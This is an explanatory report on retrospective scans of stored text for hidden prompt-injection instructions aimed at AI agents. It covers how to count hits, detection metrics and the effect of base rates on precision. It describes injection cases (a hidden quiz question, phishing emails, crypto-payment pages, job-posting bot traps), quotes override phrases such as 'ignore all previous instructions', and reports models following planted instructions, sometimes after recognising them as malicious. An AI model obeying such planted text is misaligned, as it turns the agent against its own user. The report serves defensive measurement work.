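# Scanning stored text for hidden instructions aimed at AI agents

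## What a retrospective scan is and how its results are scored

A retrospective scan searches stored text, also called data at rest, for hidden instructions. These are instructions that someone has placed in a document to steer an AI system that reads it, usually where a human reader will not notice them. The stored text might be a web archive, a company's mailboxes, a document store or a database of résumés. Most such collections were built for people and search engines to read. AI agents now read them too, and an agent can act on a sentence that a person would have skipped or never seen.

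Few stored documents contain hidden instructions, perhaps one in 100,000. Software has to find them among a great many clean documents, some of which look almost exactly like them, such as security articles that quote attacks. Whether this works depends on the classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes, here "hidden instruction" and "clean") and on what counts as success.

### How a stored sentence can redirect an agent

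An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task on someone's behalf. It reads material, chooses a next step and calls tools, which may send an email, open a web page or run code. The model takes a text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Everything that should influence the agent therefore has to go into that text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task involves.

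*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a developer writes a prompt telling the model to summarise the passage that follows. The application appends a passage, here the opening of the Declaration of Independence, and sends the combined string to the model, which returns a summary. If an attacker who controls the passage adds a last sentence telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and output "Injected," the model does so. No component has malfunctioned. The application joined two strings as its developer intended, and the model followed the later of the two requests they contained. Some applications put special markers between prompt and data, but those markers are only more tokens in the same stream.

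Older technologies had a similar fault, and engineers fixed it. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. A standard called Signaling System 7 ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Parameterised queries fixed this by ensuring that the database engine can never interpret the form's contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models will ever have such a fix. He argues that a model has no separate categories of data and instruction to enforce,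 because it only ever handles the next token. Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, or label the data as data. Both lower the risk, but they impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

Early work on such attacks assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (*Not what you've signed up for*, 2023) pointed out that an attacker can instead leave text where a model will later read it for someone else, which they named indirect prompt injection. In one of their demonstrations, Bing's chat assistant could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and instructions on the page took effect even when the user could not see them. The delivery routes they listed include web pages that an attacker pushes up the search rankings, emails, code in public repositories, and files in a private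 collection that a model searches offline.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five printed questions and, in one version of the PDF, a sixth that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Two AI assistants, asked for a worked answer sheet, noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. That was an experiment, but criminals use the same trick. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with one message for the human recipient and another, hidden, for the recipient's AI assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency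 payments.

Whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction is a separate matter and varies greatly by model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked each of the 13 frontier models at least once. Some later models resist far better. The Decoder reported that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and that in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts.

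An attack in a stored document is also at a disadvantage because its author cannot adjust it to the model that eventually reads it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest ready-made attack on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time, while the strongest attack written for that model worked 81% of the time.

Old text is still not safe to ignore, because documents outlast models and nobody can say which model will read an archive next year. Some attacks also carry over from one model to another, especially from a robust model to a weaker one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing hidden instructions. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they read the page as plain text, while compliance fell to between 0.2%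 and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Document stores often keep only the plain text.

### Searching afterwards and screening at reading time

Most defences check text as an agent reads it. A detector screens the model's input, letting through whatever looks benign and blocking the rest. Jacob and colleagues distinguish between a detector that a developer runs inside one application and one that a model provider runs on all incoming traffic. The second is harder because the detector must also avoid flagging ordinary chat. Anthropic pairs its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, with classifiers that look for commands in hidden text, doctored images and deceptive page elements. When the classifiers find one, they change Claude's behaviour. These checks run while a user waits, so a false alarm interrupts the user's work, and a miss may let the attack through immediately.

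No user is waiting for the results of a retrospective scan. A false alarm goes to a reviewer, and a missed instruction stays in the collection, where a later scan may still catch it. The scan can therefore be slow, but the volume of text limits the time available for each document. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, in roughly four weeks on 50 parallel workers. That half contained 1.2 billion URLs, so each took about a tenth of a second of worker time, including the download. They rejected machine-learning detectors as too resource-intensive at that scale. A firm with two million documents could spend far longer on each.

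The stored text also stays the same, so anyone can repeat the scan. Google chose Common Crawl for its search partly because others could reproduce the work, and by repeating the search on several editions it found a 32% relative rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Later scans can also use detectors and knowledge that did not exist when the text was stored, whereas a tool screening a document in 2024 had one chance to check it, using what was known then.

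A scan can also compare documents with one another, which a detector looking at one input at a time cannot do. Khodayari and colleagues grouped their validated finds by wording and got 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of all cases. One template, an order to ignore all previous instructions and return a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 different hosts. That many copies suggest a shared snippet or a common source, though any one of them might look like a webmaster's joke on its own. Searchers can then look for the template's exact wording elsewhere.

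A retrospective scan has no information about the user's task, and text that hijacks one task may be harmless to another. The text of Howard's sixth problem is an ordinary algebra question in an algebra quiz. It is an intrusion only because the user could not see it and had asked for answers to the quiz on the page. A scan also cannot show what an agent did. For live systems, David C recommends logging enough to detect an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call, and notes that failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining the method. A stored collection has no such logs, so scanning it can prove that a hidden instruction was present but cannot show whether any agent read it.

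Users will not reliably report these attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that people tend to see only an agent's final response, and that an attack can carry out its harmful action without leaving a trace there. An organisation that searches only after receiving complaints may therefore take a long time to find an attack.

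Scans are usually run on one of four occasions. The easiest time is before an organisation indexes a collection for an agent, because no agent has read the text yet and setting a document aside causes little disruption. Another is after somebody publishes a new attack pattern. For example, a company that read about Barracuda's phishing emails in October 2026 could search the mail it had already delivered. After an incident, investigators look for the document that triggered the agent's behaviour and then for similar ones. Researchers also scan to measure prevalence, as Google did. They may remove nothing, but they must know how often their detector errs, and they must keep the method constant if they want to report a trend.

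The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the reason for the scan. Someone investigating an incident will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a copy of the hidden instructions, while a team clearing ten million files for indexing may not have the staff to review that many.

### The measures

Take a collection of 1,000 documents, 10 of which contain a hidden instruction. A detector flags 28 documents, and a full check of the collection gives these (invented) counts:

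| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean documents | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of documents that contain a hidden instruction, 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of those documents that the scan flags, 8 in 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that the scan flags, 20 in 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that do contain a hidden instruction, 8 in 28, or about 29%.

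Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one row of the table. Precision uses a column, which combines the rows, so it depends on the number of clean documents as well as on the detector, and it falls sharply when true cases are rare. Reviewers can work out precision by reading the 28 flagged documents. In a real scan nobody reads the other 972, so nobody knows about the 2 missed cases, and recall has to be estimated some other way.

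Accuracy, the share of all documents that the detector classifies correctly, is useless here because hidden instructions are so rare. The detector in the table finds eight of the ten documents that contain them and classifies 978 of 1,000 documents correctly, an accuracy of 97.8%. A detector that flags nothing would find none of the ten but classify the other 990 correctly, an accuracy of 99%. If only one document in 100,000 contained hidden instructions, flagging nothing would score 99.999%.

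Most detectors give each document a score and flag those that score above a threshold the operator picks. Suppose the operator of this detector lowers the threshold, and it now flags 9 true cases and 60 clean documents. Recall rises to 90% and the false-positive rate to about 6%, but precision falls to 13%. If the operator instead raises the threshold until the detector flags 5 true cases and 3 clean documents, recall is 50% and precision is 62.5%. Because the same detector can produce such different results, a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

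Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its loosest. The area is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean document, with a tie counting as half.

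When true cases are rare, AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose that in the same collection, 20 clean documents, such as security articles full of quoted attacks, score higher than all 10 true cases, and the other 970 clean documents score lower. Each true case then outranks 970 of 990 clean documents, so the AUROC is 0.98. But a reviewer who starts with the highest scores reads 20 documents before finding a hidden instruction. AUROC obscures this problem at strict thresholds because it averages over all thresholds, including loose ones that no operator of a large scan would choose.

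Jacob and colleagues therefore compare detectors by their recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This is closer to what an operator needs to know, but measuring it requires a large test set. On 990 clean documents, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises one false alarm on average, and more than a third of the time it raises none. A detector with a rate of 0.01% also usually raises none, so telling the two apart takes ten thousand clean documents or more.

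## Deciding what counts as a hit, and how often hits occur

To measure recall, precision or the base rate, searchers must be able to tell which documents are true cases. This is often unclear with hidden instructions. People write messages to AI systems for friendly and defensive reasons as well as hostile ones, and the base rate depends heavily on which of these messages the searchers count.

### Cases that a labelling rule has to settle

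Khodayari and colleagues counted a text as a hit if it functioned as an instruction to a model or agent, regardless of the writer's motive, the harm the text could do, or the chance that a model would obey it. They left out text that only described, quoted or explained such an instruction.

A tutorial that quotes "ignore all previous instructions" does not count as a hit, because its author is showing the sentence to human readers. A reviewer can usually tell this from the surrounding paragraph, but a model reading the same page may not. An attacker could also place a working instruction on a page that looks like a tutorial, so the reviewer has to judge whether the sentence is meant for human readers or for an AI agent.

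Pranks count as hits. For example, one page in the collection tells models to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Few people would call this an attack, but it is an instruction to a model, and a model that obeyed it would abandon its task.

A site owner's helpful note to AI summarisers is also a hit. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google's researchers class such notes as harmless, along with pranks. One example is a request that AI summaries tell users to check the facts for themselves. Google adds that one such instruction could easily turn malicious if its author used it to spread misinformation or redirect users to another site. The wording would hardly change, which is a reason to count the benign version and record its purpose separately.

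Traps for bots also count as hits, although the people who set them are defending themselves. One job advertisement includes a rule that AI assistants must begin automated applications with the phrase "I AM A BOT", and a note that humans should disregard it. Another trap is an instruction to request a particular page and send the agent's model name and the sum of two numbers. An employer who receives a thousand machine-written applications has an understandable reason to set a trap, but the agent's user still gets something they did not ask for.

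A visible "do not train on this page" is the hardest case to classify. It may be meant for the people who run a crawler, much as a copyright line is, and a model summarising the page can do nothing about it. Khodayari and colleagues list a sentence of this kind among their data-protection prompts, but the examples they print mostly combine the notice with an override, such as a licence statement that opens with "Ignore all previous instructions". Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, a study of the files site owners publish to give language models a short map of a site, instead lists 342 files with a no-training notice under publishing policy, separately from instructions aimed at the model. Either choice is defensible, but scans that choose differently will not produce comparable rates.

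Hidden keywords do not count as hits under the functional rule. A job applicant who adds a white-on-white list of skills to a résumé wants to influence the software that reads it, but the list contains no instructions. A recruiter who wants to find such résumés would need a second label for them.

Some dangerous text contains no instructions. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files on the domains of defence contractors and other large companies. In 120 of them, the researchers found references to code packages or domain names that nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that would report back when a machine ran them. The first report came within an hour. Nobody had planted anything in those files, so even an accurate search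 for hidden instructions should not flag them.

The number of hits depends heavily on the rule used to count them. *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (Common Crawl, 2026) grades 584,107 files by severity. Of these, 3,793 contain mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and another 102 are promotional, with lines such as "always recommend our product". Only 10 matched the patterns of a classic override, and Common Crawl staff read all ten and found that six were false matches. Three came from technical writing that explained the special markers used in model prompts, and the other three contained the words "you are now" by chance. The four genuine cases were a security researcher's labelled trap, a request that the reader become a catgirl, a joke about poisoning crawler logs, and a "training policy" that told the model to bark like a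 dog and fetch another page.

The hit rate falls from about one file in 150 when every attempt to steer a model counts to one in 146,000 when only genuine overrides count. If a hit also required an intention to harm, the count might well be zero.

An organisation can record several facts about each find, instead of a single yes or no, so that it doesn't have to commit to one of these answers. Reviewers could note whether the text addresses a model, whether a person would see it, what would happen if a model complied, and who seems to have placed it. Anyone can then recount the finds under a stricter or looser rule without rereading them.

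### How Khodayari and colleagues counted the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched for fixed phrases because they needed a method fast enough for 1.2 billion URLs. They collected wordings from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, and identified the recurring patterns: overriding instructions, changing the model's role, and extracting what the model has in its context. They then substituted other verbs and nouns into these patterns to produce 3,963 phrases. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the phrases in a single pass through the text, so the search time grew in proportion to the amount of text.

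The search of Common Crawl produced 27,860 candidate matches on 20,350 pages. For each match the team saved the surrounding 1,000 characters, its position in the server's response and the element that contained it. They merged matches that agreed on all of these, so that they could judge a family of copies together. Validation then went through six steps:

1. They accepted every match in an HTTP header as a true case. Headers are lines that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers do not display.
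2. They read a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining groups to learn which harmless kinds recur, such as tutorials, source code and documentation.
3. They gave the same label to candidates that shared HTML tags, URL parameters and a page topic with an entry from that sample.
4. They sorted the unresolved candidates by domain and topic, and opened representative pages in a browser.
5. They gave priority to text concealed by styling, or containing phrases like "if you are an LLM", and checked how it appeared on the page.
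6. They read whatever was left one by one.

This left 12,075 confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (a host is one named web server, such as www.example.com). About 8 in every million of the 1.2 billion URLs were affected, or one in 124,000. Among the 24.8 million hosts, the rate was one in 87,000. The working figure of one document in 100,000 lies between these two rates.

Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound, and the main reason is that they searched for a list of 3,963 phrases. "Set aside the brief you were given" means the same as "ignore all previous instructions", but may not match any phrase on the list. The search can also miss instructions in other languages, disguised spellings and text inside images. Common Crawl has little material from behind logins, and its crawler may receive a harmless page from a site that sends its instruction only to visitors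 it identifies as particular AI agents. Nobody knows how many instructions were missed for these reasons.

A lower bound also requires that the confirmed cases be genuine, and the first validation step is a weak point here. On Common Crawl, 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed instructions were in headers, where nobody reviewed the individual matches. Khodayari and colleagues reasoned that phrases like these are very unlikely to occur in a standard header by accident. That is plausible, but including the header matches raises the confirmation rate. Of all 27,860 matches, 43% were confirmed. Without the header matches, the rate is 30% (6,667 of 22,452). The researchers do not report the 30% figure, but it follows from their counts. It is the better guide for anyone planning a phrase search of documents without headers, such as résumés or contracts, though the mix of harmless matches there will be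 different.

### How far two reviewers agree

Two reviewers each labelled a separate part of the candidates, so most entries had at most one reader. The team drew 200 entries from each reviewer's part for cross-validation, and the reviewers discussed their disagreements and re-examined ambiguous cases until they reached consensus. Khodayari and colleagues do not report how often the two disagreed beforehand, which would have shown how much the count depends on who did the labelling.

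The simplest measure of agreement between two reviewers is the share of entries they label the same way. Some of that agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers label 400 candidates. Both call 160 of them hits and 200 of them clean. They disagree on the other 40, and each reviewer calls 20 of those hits. Observed agreement is 90%. Each reviewer calls 45% of candidates hits, so by chance they would agree on 0.45² + 0.55², or 50.5%. Kappa is then about 0.80, which most researchers would accept.

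Now suppose that the 400 entries come straight from the collection and hits are rare. Both reviewers call the same 2 entries hits, each calls 2 more entries hits that the other calls clean, and they agree that the remaining 394 are clean. Observed agreement rises to 99%, but chance agreement is already 98%, and kappa falls to about 0.49. The reviewers agree on only 2 of the 4 hits each found. A team that reports 99% agreement on a random sample of stored text may therefore have a poor labelling rule. Measuring agreement on candidates is more informative because both labels are common there.

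A high kappa shows only that the reviewers agree with each other. Two people with the same wrong idea about "do not train" notices will agree on every one of them. The entries they disagree on are worth keeping because they usually show where the written rule needs another sentence.

### Pages, hosts and repeated wording

The 9,676 pages come from only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each, but the number per host varies widely with the source of the instructions. Site operators had put instructions on 7,491 pages across 179 hosts. Another 2,058 pages, on 25 hosts, had instructions in material that third parties had supplied to a platform, such as job postings. The remaining 127 pages, on 81 hosts, had instructions in comments and other user contributions.

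The number of hosts is a better measure than the number of pages of how many site operators add hidden instructions, since one line in a server's configuration can add an instruction to every page of a site. On a jobs platform, the number of pages is the better measure, because one host may contain postings from hundreds of independent employers and counting it once would hide nearly all of them. Anyone cleaning a collection needs the number of pages in either case, because an agent may read any of them.

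Concentration also makes the page rate unstable. The team supplemented Common Crawl with Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find internet-facing servers by scanning network addresses. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. One template, which tells the model to write a story about some topic, accounted for 1,463 of those pages, an eighth of the total, on just two hosts. If the two operators deleted a line each, the page count would drop by an eighth while the host count barely moved. (The extra cases from Censys and Shodan cannot contribute to a base rate, because the team asked those services for matching servers and has no count of everything searched.)

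Of the 363 templates, 54 cover 95% of cases, which helps a searcher who has a list of known wordings, while 144 appeared only once. The concentration is partly a product of the method, since a search for fixed phrases finds texts that resemble one another. The method also partly explains why 99% of the instructions try to override the model's task, since many of the search phrases were themselves overrides.

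### What the instructions were for

The reviewers also coded the purpose of each instruction, sometimes assigning more than one. Disruption was the most common purpose, with 8,894 of the 15,387 cases, and nearly all of these were requests for junk such as random numbers. Protecting data accounted for 4,093 cases and identifying bots for 3,096. The reviewers could not determine a purpose for 2,632. There were 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputation, such as demands for a positive review or the top score for a job candidate.

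Attempts to steal data were rare, with 13 cases on 10 pages. Another 157 cases, on 141 pages, contained destructive commands, such as an order to delete a database, though some of those were surely jokes. Counting only theft and destructive commands would leave at most 151 of the 11,722 pages, or 1.3%. If that share also holds for the Common Crawl pages alone, the base rate falls from 8 pages per million to about 0.1 per million.

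Requiring instructions to be hidden would change the count much less. About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as headers and comments. When the team reloaded the pages in January 2026, they found that only 236 of the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements were visible to a person.

### How long the instructions last

The team looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive and ran the same search on them. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an instruction. The share was 77% at six months and 66% at twelve.

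These figures show that many instructions are old, but not how long a new one lasts. The team started from pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so any that an owner had added and removed before then are missing. The January 2026 visit gives a rough idea of how quickly instructions disappear. About three months after the crawl, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions in page elements (34%) had gone, in some cases because a job listing had expired or a form had changed. This count excludes instructions in headers, which may well last longer, so it does not directly contradict the earlier figures. The removals are a reason for a retrospective scan to search the stored copy. A reviewer who checks a match on the live page will sometimes find nothing and may wrongly mark it as a false alarm.

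### Whether the instructions work

The label does not depend on whether the instruction succeeds. Most of these instructions fail, so requiring success would leave most of them out of the count. For 5,200 summarisation trials, the team drew 100 distinct instructions at random, gave each model the page in four formats and checked every answer by hand. Models followed the instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models, 1.2% for large open models, 0.6% for medium-sized models and 0.6% for closed models such as GPT-5.4.

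Models complied less often on pages that kept their structure, partly because they sometimes failed to read the page. Full HTML and raw server responses were too long for some models, which produced errors in 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the raw ones, against 0.7% for plain text. Closed models pointed out the instruction in 25% of trials and small models in 5%. In six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

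The test involved no tools, and the team did not measure whether an instruction that altered a summary would also alter an agent's later actions. The results also give each distinct wording equal weight, so they do not show how often a model would obey the instructions as they occur on the web, where a few wordings dominate. They do give a reason to label instructions whether or not they work, because a count of only those that work would change with every new model even if the stored text stayed the same.

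### A separate scan of headers

A year later, Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents, searched only the headers. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) covers 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. Servers on 7,959 sites sent a header written for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers gave the location of a resource, and 6,989 sites used one particular header to point to their llms.txt file. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks.

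A reviewer who counted every header addressed to an AI would thus report 265 times as many sites as one who counted only injection attempts. The signposts are hard to classify under the functional rule, because "the file for language models is here" gives an agent a location without instructing it to go there. Andrews puts them in a separate class and advises operators to treat the pages the signposts point to as new and untrusted, which seems right.

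The scan also helps in judging the headers that Khodayari and colleagues accepted unread. Of the 30 sites, 24 used a header named X-AI, the most common name in the earlier collection. Andrews found that header names alone are poor evidence, since a detector that relied on them would have flagged 910 sites whose headers had nothing to do with AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues matched the wording instead of the name, so most of the headers they accepted probably are instructions to models. Judging by the Signals Corps results, many are probably also pranks.

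In Andrews's tests, three Claude models running in the coding agent Claude Code came across planted headers and did not act on them by default. But when the user had asked them to follow the site's instructions, they complied in seven of nine runs.

### Agent skills and agent forums

The functional rule works for web pages but not for agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that users install to teach an agent a task. Every skill functions as an instruction to a model, so the rule would give a skill registry a base rate of 100%. A searcher needs a different test, such as whether the skill directs the agent to do things that its description does not mention and its user would not expect.

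Published figures for skills mostly measure something broader than hidden instructions. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) cites a measurement in which 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability, but that includes data leaks and excessive privileges as well as injection. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 skills, with 6.7 million installations between them, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Any hostile text would be on another server and might not exist yet, so a scan of the registry can flag the reference but cannot check the text an agent will later fetch.

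*Technical Report* (2026), a security analysis of skill registries, reports that 91% of confirmed malicious skills used prompt injection. This figure does not measure how common malicious skills are, but it suggests that scanning the text of skills can find many of the malicious ones, since the injected instructions prepare the agent to accept code that a person would reject.

There are several counts for Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. In *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) found that 506 of 19,802 posts from the site's first days (2.6%) contained embedded instructions to manipulate other agents. One account had written 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates, asking agents to upvote a post and follow another account. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, published by Simula,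 the institute where the two work, describes a later shift from manipulation towards spam and cryptocurrency posts.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, used a larger set of posts from the same observatory and measured how many contained language that might prompt action. They counted any post with at least one word or phrase from a list that included "use", "run", "should" and "how to". By this definition, 18.4% of posts were hits, seven times the earlier rate. They reasonably present this as a measure of how often agents share instructions. It would be a very misleading measure of attacks, because harmless posts, including most posts about cookery, would also count.

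Keane's student project, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), falls in between. He sorted 137,014 Moltbook posts and comments by keyword and counted 13,799 injections, or 10.1%. One of his seven categories was embedded marketing, which many other searchers would call spam. Keane also reports a rate of 18.85% for an earlier, smaller sample and attributes the difference to one very active account. But his counts for that sample, 4,209 out of 47,735, give 8.8%, so the data show no decline between the two samples. With the same method, he found rates of 0.5% and 2.5% on two other agent forums.

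The table converts these counts to a common unit.

| Collection | Number examined | What counted as a hit | Hits | Hits per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, October 2025 (Khodayari and colleagues) | 1.2 billion URLs | Functions as an instruction to a model, and matches a listed phrase | 9,676 pages | 0.8 |
| HTTP headers, September 2026 (Andrews) | 217 million responses | Injection attempt | 30 sites | No rate: sites counted against responses |
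| llms.txt files (Signals Corps) | 113,457 sites | Injection attempt | 2 | 1.8 |
| llms.txt files, July 2026 (Common Crawl) | 584,107 files | Override, confirmed by reading | 4 | 0.7 |
| The same files (Common Crawl) | 584,107 files | Any match for steering, promotion or override | 3,905 | 670 |
| Moltbook posts (Riegler and Gautam) | 19,802 | Embedded instruction to manipulate agents | 506 | 2,600 |
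| Moltbook posts and comments (Keane) | 137,014 | Keywords in seven categories, including marketing | 13,799 | 10,100 |
| Moltbook posts (Manik and Wang) | 39,026 | Any listed word that might prompt action | 7,173 | 18,400 |
| Agent skills (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*) | 142,836 | Refers to untrusted outside instructions | 17,822 | 12,500 |
| Agent skills (*Trojan's Whisper*) | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability of any kind | 26.1% of skills | 26,100 |

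The three usable rates for strict rules on the open web range from 0.7 to 1.8 per 100,000. One rests on four cases and another on two, so their agreement may be partly luck. All three also come from searches for explicit wording. Still, one in 100,000 is a fair starting assumption for ordinary web text when only recognisable overrides count.

The rates for forums and skills are thousands of times higher, and it is hard to say how much of the gap is real. People have more reason to write to agents where agents are the main readers, so we would expect a higher rate on Moltbook. But the rules for counting hits there are also looser, and one account can supply a noticeable share of the hits. None of these studies applied the rule of Khodayari and colleagues to Moltbook, or Keane's keywords to the web.

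The table has no row for email or code repositories. Greshake and colleagues named both as delivery routes, and Barracuda has found hidden instructions in phishing mail, but its findings don't give a rate without a count of the messages searched. A company that wants to scan its mailboxes cannot safely assume that the web rate applies to them. It could label a random sample of its own mail first, but if one message in 100,000 contained a hidden instruction, a sample of 10,000 would contain none about nine times out of ten.

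## What rarity does to precision

When one document in 100,000 is a true case, a detector that would do well in most other jobs produces almost nothing but false alarms. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, 8 true cases per million, a collection of a billion web pages contains 8,000 pages with a hidden instruction and 999,992,000 clean ones. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 7,200 of the 8,000, along with 9,999,920 clean pages. Its precision is 0.07%, so a reviewer who opens flagged pages at random will find a hidden instruction about once in 1,390 pages.

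### The formula

Call the base rate π, recall R, the false-positive rate F and the number of documents N. The collection contains πN true cases, and the detector flags πRN of them. It also contains (1 − π)N clean documents, and the detector flags (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags. N appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

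The size of the collection therefore does not affect precision. In the next table, only the false-positive rate changes, while the billion pages, the base rate and the recall stay the same.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,200 | 9,999,920 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 7,200 | 999,992 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 7,200 | 99,999 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7,200 | 10,000 | 42% |
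| 1 in a million | 7,200 | 1,000 | 88% |

For half the flags to be true, the detector can make only 7,200 false flags, or about 7 per million clean pages, and for nine in ten to be true, only 0.8 per million. The table's figures are optimistic because they keep recall fixed, while a stricter threshold would normally lower it somewhat.

Better recall raises precision only slightly. A detector that found all 8,000 cases with a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 0.08% instead of 0.07%. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision.

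The same detector performs quite differently when only 1% of documents contain a hidden instruction. In a collection of 10,000 documents, it flags 90 of the 100 true cases and 99 of the 9,900 clean documents, so its precision is 48%. At the 2.6% rate that Riegler and Gautam counted on Moltbook, precision would be 71%. A detector that works well on an agent forum may therefore be close to useless on the open web if hidden instructions are much rarer there.

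### The same result in odds

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the number of true cases for each clean document. Before the scan, the odds that a document is a true case are π / (1 − π). Among the flagged documents they are

π / (1 − π) × R / F

The first factor depends only on the collection. The second, R/F, which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio, describes the detector at one threshold on one kind of text. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a ratio of 90. On the web, that ratio turns odds of 1 to 125,000 into odds of about 1 to 1,390. On the collection with a 1% base rate, it turns odds of 1 to 99 into 90 to 99. Half the flags are true when R/F equals the number of clean documents per true case, which is 125,000 on the web and 99 in the other collection.

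The odds form can also convert a published precision to another base rate. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) report the precision of two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, that they trained to classify prompts. They give figures for inputs in which 10%, 1% and 0.1% are true cases. At 10%, DeBERTa's precision is 0.893, so the odds that a flagged input is a true case are about 8.3 to 1. The odds before flagging were 1 to 9, so its R/F is about 75. The other two base rates give the same ratio, as they should. DistilBERT's ratio is about 39. The last three rows below use these ratios to extend the published figures.

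| True cases | DeBERTa precision | DistilBERT precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 1% | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.01% (extended) | 0.74% | 0.39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (extended) | 0.075% | 0.039% |
| 8 per million (extended) | 0.060% | 0.031% |

At the web rate, a reviewer would read about 1,700 of DeBERTa's flags for each hidden instruction, and about 3,200 of DistilBERT's. Shire and Kim chose the thresholds on data in which about half the prompts were attacks. They also report a slightly stricter threshold, at which DeBERTa flags 1% of clean prompts and still finds 98.4% of attacks. This raises the ratio of attacks found to clean prompts flagged, both as percentages, from 75 to 98. At the web rate, the ratio would have to be 125,000 for half the flags to be correct.

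### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to software that searches a computer's activity logs for signs of a break-in. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

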